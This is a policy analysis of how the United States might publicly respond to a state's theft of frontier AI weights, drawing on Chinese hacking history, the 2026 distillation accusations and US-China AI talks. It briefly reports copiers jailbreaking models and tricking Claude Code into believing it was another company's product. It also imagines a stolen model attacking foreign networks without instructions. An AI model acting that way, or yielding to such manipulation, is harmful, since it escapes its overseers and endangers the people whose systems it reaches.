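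The most dangerous response to a Chinese theft would be to sabotage China's data centers. This would hurt China, which has little computing power to spare, but the damage might not last. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. To hold China back for long, the United States would have to damage many data centers or keep attacking them. China could strike American data centers in return, and it has nuclear weapons.

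Voters probably wouldn't demand sabotage of the responsible state's data centers. Most large data centers are civilian infrastructure, and few Americans wanted cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure after SolarWinds. Support for sabotage would come from officials who feared losing the AI lead, and they could fear that even if the theft were never made public.

Announcing the theft could make sabotage harder, because it would warn the thief to guard its data centers and move its copies of the weights. It would also make sabotage hard to deny, since everyone would guess who had caused a sudden failure at a Chinese data center. But officials whose secret proposals for sabotage had been rejected might win approval once the president was under public pressure to respond.

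Publicity would be most likely to produce a harsh response if the stolen model later contributed to deaths. For example, hackers might use it to shut down hospitals or a power grid, and investigators might trace the attack to the stolen copy. In the experiments, deaths increased support for military force more than any other factor. The pressure could be worse for a government that had kept the theft secret, because voters would learn about the deaths, the foreign state's theft and their own leaders' secrecy all at once.

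## Whether naming the thief deters further theft

Publicly naming a state that stole AI weights probably won't be enough to deter it from stealing again. Chinese hacking of foreign companies fell sharply after mid-2014, but the United States also brought criminal charges and threatened sanctions in that period, and China purged and reorganized its army, so naming may not have caused the drop by itself. In 2026 American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, and Anthropic later reported far more copying than it had at first.

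### How naming could deter

Egloff's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* distinguishes identifying who carried out an intrusion from naming them publicly. Public naming could make a state hesitate before it steals again, most obviously by damaging its reputation, which matters to a state that wants foreign customers for its technology or a say in international rules. But Egloff notes that some states don't care about being named, and that some may even take it as recognition of their power. A state that has been accused many times also has less reputation to lose.

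Naming the thief can also expose its tools. In 2020 the NSA and FBI published details of malware that Russian military intelligence had used against computers running Linux. Defenders then knew what to look for, while the Russians had to find out how the Americans had discovered the malware and perhaps build a replacement. AI is making such tools easier to rebuild. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents tested malware against security products and rewrote it until the products could no longer detect it. The operation matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds hack. The US government had publicly blamed Russia for that hack five years earlier.

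People whom prosecutors charge by name risk arrest if they travel to countries that might extradite them. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, the spy in the aircraft engine case, in 2018 and sent him to the United States. The risk is limited, though, because most hackers never need to leave their country, and China got Xu back in a prisoner swap in 2024.

Allies can also impose their own sanctions, which they would find hard to explain without a public accusation. Egloff adds that people who can't see the secret evidence have more reason to believe an accusation when several governments make it together. Finally, the victim can threaten a harsher response if the thief tries again.

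Officials can privately warn other AI companies about a thief's tools and threaten the thief. But they need publicity to damage the thief's reputation, and usually to bring charges or organize allied sanctions.

### When theft still pays

A state deciding whether to steal a model can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. Theft pays if

sV > K + d(R + fP).

Here V is the value of the model to the thief, s is the chance that the operation succeeds, and K is its cost. The chance that the victim publicly names the thief is d, whether or not the theft succeeds. R is the harm that naming does by itself, such as lost reputation and exposed tools. P is the size of any further penalty, and f is the chance that it follows.

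Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to the thief. That is a reasonable figure, since *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a projection that a single training run will cost more than that by 2027. Suppose also that the operation costs $20 million, the chance of being named is 40 percent, the harm from naming itself is $100 million, and the possible penalty is $2 billion.

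| Chance of success | Chance of a penalty after naming | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | $500 million | $60 million | Yes |
| 50% | 10% | $500 million | $140 million | Yes |
| 50% | 60% | $500 million | $540 million | No |
| 10% | 10% | $100 million | $140 million | No |

In the first row, shame would have to cost the thief $1.2 billion to deter the theft, 12 times what the example assumes. A possible $2 billion penalty deters the thief only if the thief believes the penalty is at least 55 percent likely. In the last row, better security cuts the theft's chance of success to 10 percent, so even a weak threat is enough to deter it.

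The numbers are invented, and a government that believed a model could automate AI research might value it at many times $1 billion. But the gain in the first row exceeds the cost by so much that shame would be too weak to deter theft under most plausible assumptions. Naming the thief also comes after the weights are stolen, so it can deter only later thefts, by changing what states believe about d, f and P.

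### Chinese commercial hacking after 2013

The best evidence that naming the thief can deter further theft comes from Chinese hacking of foreign companies. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published *APT1*, a report that traced years of intrusions to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. Mandiant said the unit had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organizations since 2006. It also released more than 3,000 technical clues for defenders to use, so the report exposed the hackers' tools as well as naming their unit.

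The unit went quiet, but three months later Mandiant told the New York Times that the hackers were back to 60 to 70 percent of their earlier activity, often attacking the same victims from new servers.

On May 19, 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398 with hacking five companies and a labor union. These were the first American charges against another state's hackers for commercial spying. China called the accusations fabricated, and none of the five has stood trial.

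In June 2016 FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, published *Red Line Drawn*, a report on 262 network compromises by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China. The number of compromises active in a month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had no commercial reason to invent a decline.

According to FireEye, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year after Mandiant's report and more than a year before President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to support commercial hacking. The report is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline by itself. The timing fits the indictments best, but other events in China at the time may also have contributed.

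Xi's campaign against corruption had reached the top of the army by June 2014, when the Communist Party expelled Xu Caihou, who had been one of the army's two most senior officers. Military hackers who had been stealing from companies for private profit had good reason to stop, whatever American prosecutors did. Xi also moved the army's hacking units into the Strategic Support Force, but he didn't create that organization until the end of 2015. The reorganization could have prolonged the decline in hacking but probably didn't start it.

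FireEye may also have missed some intrusions, making the decline look larger than it was. The company found that the remaining intrusions were more focused, and hackers who had read Mandiant's report knew how they had been detected. Much of the hacking was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were often harder to catch. American prosecutors later charged three men from a security firm in Guangzhou over several intrusions, including one at the German company Siemens. The prosecutors said the hackers had taken 407 gigabytes of Siemens's business data in 2015, during the supposed decline.

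By 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China had resumed its commercial hacking. That December, prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security to break into firms that run other companies' computer systems, and several allies joined the United States in blaming China. The United States and a larger group of allies blamed China again in July 2021, after hackers broke into Microsoft email servers around the world, but they announced no sanctions. The Salt Typhoon campaign against phone networks became public in 2024.

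Publicity, charges and the threat of sanctions together probably helped reduce Chinese commercial hacking for a few years. FireEye credited exposure and American pressure as well as the military reforms. The effect of naming alone is much harder to judge, though the unit's quick return in 2013 suggests it would have been a pause of a few months.

The same drop in intrusions would help less against theft of weights. Cutting intrusions by more than 80 percent protects many manufacturers, because each intrusion yields only one company's secrets. But only a few companies have frontier models, and a thief needs just one successful intrusion to get a model.

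### The accusations of 2026

American companies made the first accusations of 2026, and the US government then made its own. All of them were about distillation, not the theft of weights.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI, in a letter to a House committee | DeepSeek | How its employees got around access restrictions |
| February | Google | No company by name | One campaign of more than 100,000 prompts |
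| February 23 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Number of exchanges and how Anthropic traced them |
| April 23 | White House memo | "Foreign entities, principally based in China" | A statement that the government had such information |
| July 22 | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Moonshot | None for the claim about its new model |
| September 8 | NSA, FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Lists of the models copied and the skills sought |

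The most detailed early account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic had high confidence in these findings, but outsiders couldn't check them because its post summarized the evidence without including the account records.

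The value of the copying depends partly on its scale. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, though CNAS describes the difference as orders of magnitude. The three companies' shares were also far from equal. If all the exchanges were about the same length, DeepSeek got only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the 6.4 billion used for R1. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert also described Moonshot's and MiniMax's use of Claude as much broader than DeepSeek's.

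In his April memo, Kratsios accused the copiers of using proxy accounts and jailbreaking models to extract protected information. According to Axios, he also wrote that developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models. This was an attempt to lower V in the inequality by making copying look less valuable, but the developers could test their models and knew better than he did how good they were.

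The weakest accusation, made in July, was that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to build K3. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

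Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the timing, saying that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes his post). His argument is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had first launched Fable on June 9, although it withdrew the model three days later, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training without starting from scratch. Still, the short window makes it less likely that most of K3's abilities came from Fable.

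In September, NSA, CISA and the FBI said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that six firms had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable data to train K3, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. The advisory was more detailed than the US government's earlier accusations, according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

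The advisory's additional detail doesn't necessarily add proof, and some of it is odd. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and another model, V3. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, and R1 had come out that January. The agencies may have merged several campaigns or had later versions of V3 in mind, but the dates as written are inconsistent. The models they list for Moonshot also include a small OpenAI model whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use.

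Independent evidence shows that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, university researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a similar way. The researchers published this work under their own names, which suggests they weren't ashamed of the practice, though the papers don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

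The evidence of state involvement is thin. Saying that a government knew about the copying is a much weaker claim than saying that it directed it, and the government documents that Reuters found encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to copy American models. If a spy agency stole weights, it would be harder to separate the theft from the agency's government.

### The accusers' interests and the Chinese replies

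The accusers all had something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argued that the copying strengthened the case for those restrictions because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. American customers were also increasingly choosing cheaper Chinese models such as Kimi. These interests gave the accused an easy reply, though they don't make the accusations false.

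The American companies' own conduct also weakened the accusations. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied. The experts Shen quoted called the July accusations "political" and "reckless", and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that the legal status of distillation was ambiguous and that Washington had turned a technical question into a matter of national security. Xiao also thought that leading American companies could use security arguments to keep out competitors.

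The three companies that Anthropic named in February hadn't responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. The Chinese government called the April memo's claims groundless (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). In July it again insisted that China's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

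The day after the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that the United States should stop making unfounded accusations, though she said she hadn't read the specific reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). The commerce ministry was harsher, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accusing Washington of a double standard and promising "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) wrote in the state-run Global Times that the advisory had provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

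The charge of a double standard has some basis. The ministry had said in July that many American companies train on Chinese models' outputs, and the American maker of the coding tool Cursor acknowledged building a product on one of Moonshot's models. But Moonshot had released that model for others to build on, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the copiers used fraudulent accounts.

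Chinese officials were a little less dismissive in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official whom Reuters interviewed. They made no concrete commitments.

A government accused of stealing weights couldn't call it normal industry practice, so it would probably deny the theft and demand evidence that the victim might not want to reveal. If outsiders believed the accusation, the theft would bring more shame than distillation does, but the example of 2026 suggests that the victim would have to publish quite a lot of evidence to persuade them.

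### Whether the copying stopped

Anthropic's figures suggest that the copying continued after February and may have grown. The later figures come from its September report, as summarized in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
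| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million from May through July |
| Alibaba | Not among those named | More than 151 million from May through July |

DeepSeek's count is about 80 times as high as before, but the periods differ, and some of the increase could be copying that Anthropic would have missed before it improved its detection. Even so, two companies it had accused by name were still sending millions of requests months later. Alibaba, which had seen what happened to them, apparently wasn't deterred either.

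Chinese developers don't seem to have lost many customers because of the accusations. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many models, showing that four of its five most-used models in early September were Chinese. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and the top model came from Tencent, which the agencies hadn't accused. But if foreign customers had been avoiding Chinese models because of the accusations, the OpenRouter data should have shown some sign of it.

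Penalties don't always work either. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricted its access to American technology. Anthropic later attributed more than 3.4 million distillation exchanges to the company over 17 days in June and July 2026. The department had listed Zhipu for helping China's military, not to stop distillation. The listing may even have encouraged distillation, because a company with fewer chips gains more from training on the answers of another company's model.

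Technical defenses seem to have done more than public accusations to limit copying. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes. This is the company's own early estimate, and distillers may find a way around the safeguards. But it supports the lesson of the worked example, in which a weak threat didn't stop the thief but a lower chance of success did. Anthropic could have installed the safeguards without publicly accusing anyone.

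Companies have customers and investors to worry about, so they should be easier to shame than a spy agency. If public accusations didn't stop companies from distilling, accusations are unlikely to stop a state from stealing weights. However, the accused companies could reasonably expect to go unpunished, because distillation is common and probably legal in many places. A state considering theft would have to take the risk of punishment more seriously.

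### How naming could encourage theft

The April memo, the July accusation and the September advisory imposed no penalties, though officials did threaten some. The memo promised to "explore a range of measures", and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The September advisory only recommended that American companies improve their detection, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

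Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* warned that the companies doing the copying could expect to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. It proposed putting them on the Entity List first, then imposing full sanctions if they didn't stop. Each step would come with clear conditions for lifting it, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to change. A follow-up there, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, argued that leaving sanctions to the president's discretion gives the government something to bargain with, but that new powers won't deter anyone until officials use them or credibly threaten to.

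Other analysts doubted that the threat was credible. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* said the April memo needed specific ways of holding the copiers accountable. Lawfare argued that Washington lacked the leverage to change much in the Chinese AI industry and probably wouldn't risk its relations with Beijing to try. The first Just Security article points out that Beijing could respond to sanctions by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry has little capacity to replace.

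If a government names a thief and then does nothing, other states may become more willing to steal. Suppose a state considering a theft thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the victim's government is firm, meaning that it punishes 80 percent of the thieves it names, and a 25 percent chance that it is lax and punishes only 10 percent. The state then puts its overall chance of being punished if named at 62.5 percent. In the earlier example, with a 50 percent chance of success, its expected cost is $560 million and its expected gain is $500 million, so it doesn't steal. Then the government names another thief and does nothing. A firm government would seldom do that, so the state lowers its estimate that the government is firm to 40 percent. Its estimated chance of punishment falls to 38 percent and its expected cost to $364 million, so it goes ahead.

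If the government had kept the first theft secret, the second state would have learned nothing about how that government treats thieves. But real governments act more slowly than this example assumes. The sanctions in the Linwei Ding case took more than two years, so a penalty may still come after a few months without one.

A publicized success also shows that theft is possible. In the last row of the earlier table, a state doesn't steal because it thinks it has only a 10 percent chance of success. If news of another state's theft raised that estimate to 30 percent, its expected gain would rise to $300 million, more than twice its expected cost. The new estimate might be too high, because the victim would try to fix the weakness and other companies would check their own security, but the state would still try. This matters most for less capable states that had thought frontier companies were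 too well protected.

Announcing a failed theft avoids this problem. It shows that the victim can detect intruders and identify who sent them, and it lowers other states' estimates of their own chances of success. The company also has no loss to explain to its investors.

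## Effects on talks between the United States and China

Public accusations of spying and theft have interrupted talks between the United States and China several times without ending them. China walked out of a cybersecurity working group in 2014, and the United States postponed a visit to Beijing in 2023. Yet in September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, about two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Publicly revealing a theft of weights would strain relations more than those accusations did. It would probably halt technical exchanges on AI safety for some months, while the presidents kept meeting.

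### How an announcement changes the talks

Publicly revealing a theft puts pressure on governments to show anger. Canceling a meeting is one of the easiest ways to do that, because it requires little sacrifice and the government can reverse it later. The revelation also makes compromise harder to defend at home. If an American president relaxed chip controls as part of a deal, critics could call it a reward for stealing. The accused government would have a similar problem, since a promise to stop could look like a confession.

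Among officials who know about it, the theft damages trust with or without an announcement. To separate this from the effect of publicity, suppose that a leader goes ahead with talks when

B > T + A.

A leader goes ahead with talks when the expected gain exceeds the harm of dealing with a government that has just stolen from the country. Once the public knows about the theft, dealing with that government also does political harm. If the first harm is 3 and the second adds 4, a summit worth 10 goes ahead even after an announcement, and a minor exchange worth 2 stops even if the theft stays secret. Publicity changes the outcome only for talks worth between 3 and 7. Technical working groups probably fall in that range more often than summits do.

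An announcement can also raise B, because it gives the victim a grievance to bargain over, and a president who has complained in public will want to gain something from the talks. The theft could also give both countries a reason to want rules, because criminals or a third state could now steal the dangerous weights from the thief. Xi told Trump in September that their countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China could support a general rule on securing powerful models while still denying that it had stolen one.

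How exposed a set of talks is depends largely on what each side has to reveal.

| Kind of talks | What each side reveals | Risk after a public theft |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges on human control of weapons | Almost nothing | Low |
| Warnings about AI incidents | That something went wrong, and perhaps in which model | Moderate |
| Exchange of testing methods | Which abilities its developers look for and how | High |
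| Checks on limits to AI development | Records, or access to data centers | Very high |

The exchange of testing methods is the part of the planned talks most vulnerable to the revelation of a theft. The two governments intend to share good practice in evaluating advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Once a theft was public, an American official would have to explain why the United States was helping China understand the model it had stolen. Losing the exchange would be a shame, because a state running a model it didn't build especially needs to know how to test it.

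### The 2014 walkout and the 2015 agreement

The United States and China set up a cyber working group in 2013 to discuss hacking and rules for how states behave online. China suspended it in May 2014, within hours of the United States charging five Chinese military officers with hacking, and said that the United States lacked sincerity. American officials had complained about the hacking for years without causing a break, which suggests that the public charges prompted the suspension. But charges also expose the named officers to arrest, and China may have been reacting to that rather than to the publicity.

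The damage didn't spread far. The two countries held their annual economic and strategic talks in Beijing that July. In November Xi hosted President Obama, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) listed areas where the two countries had agreed to expand practical cooperation, including the response to Ebola. They also jointly announced climate targets.

Hacking returned to the top of the agenda in 2015. In April Obama gave the Treasury the power to sanction foreign hackers and companies that profited from their hacking. In June the public learned of the theft of federal personnel records, and by the end of August American newspapers reported that officials had begun to prepare sanctions on Chinese companies. On September 16 Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September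 2015 State Visit*. Xi had already sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate. Sanctions were still a threat when Xi arrived on September 24. IBTimes UK's *Cybersecurity high on agenda at US-Chinese talks* quoted a Chinese spokesman, Lu Kang, as saying that the two sides still had different opinions.

They announced an agreement the next day. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) gave its terms:

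- Each government would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help concerning malicious cyber activity. Each would also cooperate with the other's investigations, as far as its own laws allowed.
- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".
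- The two would promote international norms for states' behavior online and create a group of senior experts to discuss them.
- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how each side was handling the other's requests, with a hotline for urgent problems.

The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, included the same pledge against commercial theft.

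The pledge covers only some thefts of weights. A Chinese agency that hacked an American company and passed its model to a Chinese developer would clearly break it. An agency that took the model to study or use its hacking abilities could call this ordinary espionage, which the pledge doesn't mention. A spy who carried the weights out on a drive might not break it either, because the pledge concerns only theft by cyber means.

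The public grievance probably helped produce this agreement. Sanctions are public by nature, and a state visit gave both governments a deadline. China could also sign without admitting anything, because the promise was mutual and covered future conduct. The law firm Akin Gump's commentary *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* argued that the agreement committed Xi personally and so raised the stakes for China. It also noted that the United States remained free to act against companies that had already profited. Two months later, the leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, endorsed a very similar rule.

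China may not have given up much, though, because its commercial hacking was already falling before the agreement and, according to American officials, later resumed. Still, the episode shows that an accused country can return to talks on the subject it walked out over, although it took 16 months and Washington had to threaten penalties.

### The balloon of 2023

The flight of a Chinese surveillance balloon across the United States in early 2023 is a rare example of governments handling the same incident first in private and then in public, though it didn't involve theft. The American military tracked the balloon from January 28, when it entered Alaskan airspace. President Biden knew by January 31, and American diplomats complained privately to the Chinese embassy on February 1. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was still planning to fly to Beijing that week.

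People in Montana then photographed the balloon, and the Pentagon confirmed on February 2 that it was there. Blinken postponed his trip the next day, just before he was due to leave. On February 4 an American fighter jet shot the balloon down off South Carolina, and China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to condemn China.

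Publicity seems to explain most of the American reaction to the balloon. NBC News later quoted a former official as saying that the administration had at first meant to let the balloon pass and tell nobody, although the administration denied trying to hide it. But the balloon was still over the country when Blinken postponed his trip, and he might have postponed it even without publicity if the balloon had lingered near American missile bases. Lost intelligence can't explain the reaction, because the Pentagon later concluded that the balloon had collected none while crossing the country.

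The balloon delayed diplomacy between the two countries but didn't prevent it. Blinken made the trip in June, four and a half months late. In November Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to restore military contacts and start government talks on AI. Officials held the first of those talks in Geneva in May 2024.

Nobody chose when the public would find out about the Chinese balloon in 2023. A government that announces a theft can wait until after an important meeting, but a journalist or a leaker might not wait. A disclosure would be most disruptive if it were unplanned and came just before a summit.

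### Accusations and summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The table pairs each major accusation or restriction with their next meeting.

| Public accusation or restriction | Next meeting of the presidents | Days between | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic accuses three Chinese firms, February 23 | Beijing, from May 13 | 79 | AI enters the presidents' talks |
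| White House memo on Chinese copying, April 23 | Beijing, from May 13 | 20 | As above |
| White House accuses Moonshot, July 22 | Washington, from September 23 | 63 | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| US agencies name six firms, September 8 | Washington, from September 23 | 15 | As above |
| New limits on remote access to chips, November 16 | Shenzhen, November 19 | 3 | Understanding on military AI |

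The Beijing summit had modest results. Specialists writing for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful in a commentary published a month after the White House memo, saying that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

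China's reaction was sharper in September. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the agencies' advisory, and the threat was still in the news on September 18, when Martindale (2026) published *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. That weekend the two countries' trade negotiators met in the United States and discussed AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry then described these discussions as the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultations and called the wider trade talks "candid, in-depth, and constructive".

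Xi's state visit followed from September 23 to 25. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement. Within hours, both governments published short statements that included some AI commitments.

### What the two texts say

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) match closely on AI but use different names for the technology.

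| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Neither the White House's passage on AI nor China's mentions theft, distillation or the security of models. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. China listed the AI commitments seventh of eight items.

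On September 26, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese work on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On September 28, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep using the new dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The next day, Trump met the heads of the big American AI companies and again rejected safety cooperation with China (Gillund, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*, 2026).

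Trump cited the American lead, not Chinese copying, as his reason for keeping the dialogue narrow. Michael Kratsios, the adviser who had made the accusations in April and July, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Resentment over copying may have influenced both men, but safety cooperation would have been limited even without it.

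A theft of weights would undercut Trump's argument that refusing to cooperate with China protects the American lead. If China already had the best American model, the United States would have less of a lead to protect. But the United States would have to admit this before it could cite it as a reason to share more, and Trump would be more likely to conclude that the country had already been too open.

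### Whether the dialogue has met

Whether the two countries have already held a dialogue depends on what counts as a meeting. Chinese officials say the first took place during the September trade talks, before the presidents formally created a dialogue, so both September texts refer to the "next" exchange.

It is less clear whether that next exchange took place. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't announced a date for the exchange as of November 17. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen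 on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on minimum safety measures but gave no details. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. This kind of promise can survive a theft most easily because it requires neither country to reveal anything about its models.

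In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that the presidents hadn't discussed the spying allegations in the Nvidia scandal, so leaders who want a meeting to go well can evidently leave out even a very public scandal.

### Whether the incident channel covers theft

The AI dialogue between the United States and China, as the two governments have described it, probably would not cover the theft of model weights, though nothing they have published rules it out. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security,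 according to Stan. The theft of a frontier model would fit that description.

But Bessent later described a channel through which each government warns the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That channel is better suited to an accident, such as an American model breaking into a Chinese computer system, than to a theft, where the victim would be alerting the government it suspected. The victim could still use it to confront the thief privately, if the people answering had the authority to respond.

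The channel could matter more after the theft. Suppose a stolen model that China was running began to attack networks abroad without instructions. The United States would badly need a warning that named the model, because the American developer might know how to stop it. Chinese officials would find it very hard to send that warning if they had publicly denied having the model. If the theft had stayed secret, they would have no public denial to contradict, but they would still have to admit the theft to Washington. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that a warning doesn't have to explain where a model came from.

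Another danger is that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this could happen because the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning. After a theft became public, American officials would be quicker to suspect an attack.

### Why the talks survived in 2026

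Both leaders had other reasons to keep meeting in 2026, so that year's summits are only weak evidence that accusations of theft don't hurt talks. China wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), which forecast four meetings between the presidents that year. The Trump administration had shelved sanctions on a Chinese spy agency to protect the truce. With both sides wanting the truce, B in the inequality was unusually large.

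A strong interest in better relations doesn't always protect talks, though. Both governments also wanted to steady the relationship in early 2023, but Blinken still postponed his trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. The outcomes may have differed because the balloon came as a surprise, while American officials in 2026 could choose when to make their accusations. They presumably avoided any that they expected to wreck a summit.

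The accusations were also against companies, not the Chinese state, and even the September advisory named no officials. Xi could therefore visit Washington without having to answer for an act of his own government. In July, Chinese officials privately told the Americans that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, which they could hardly have done if their own spies had been accused.

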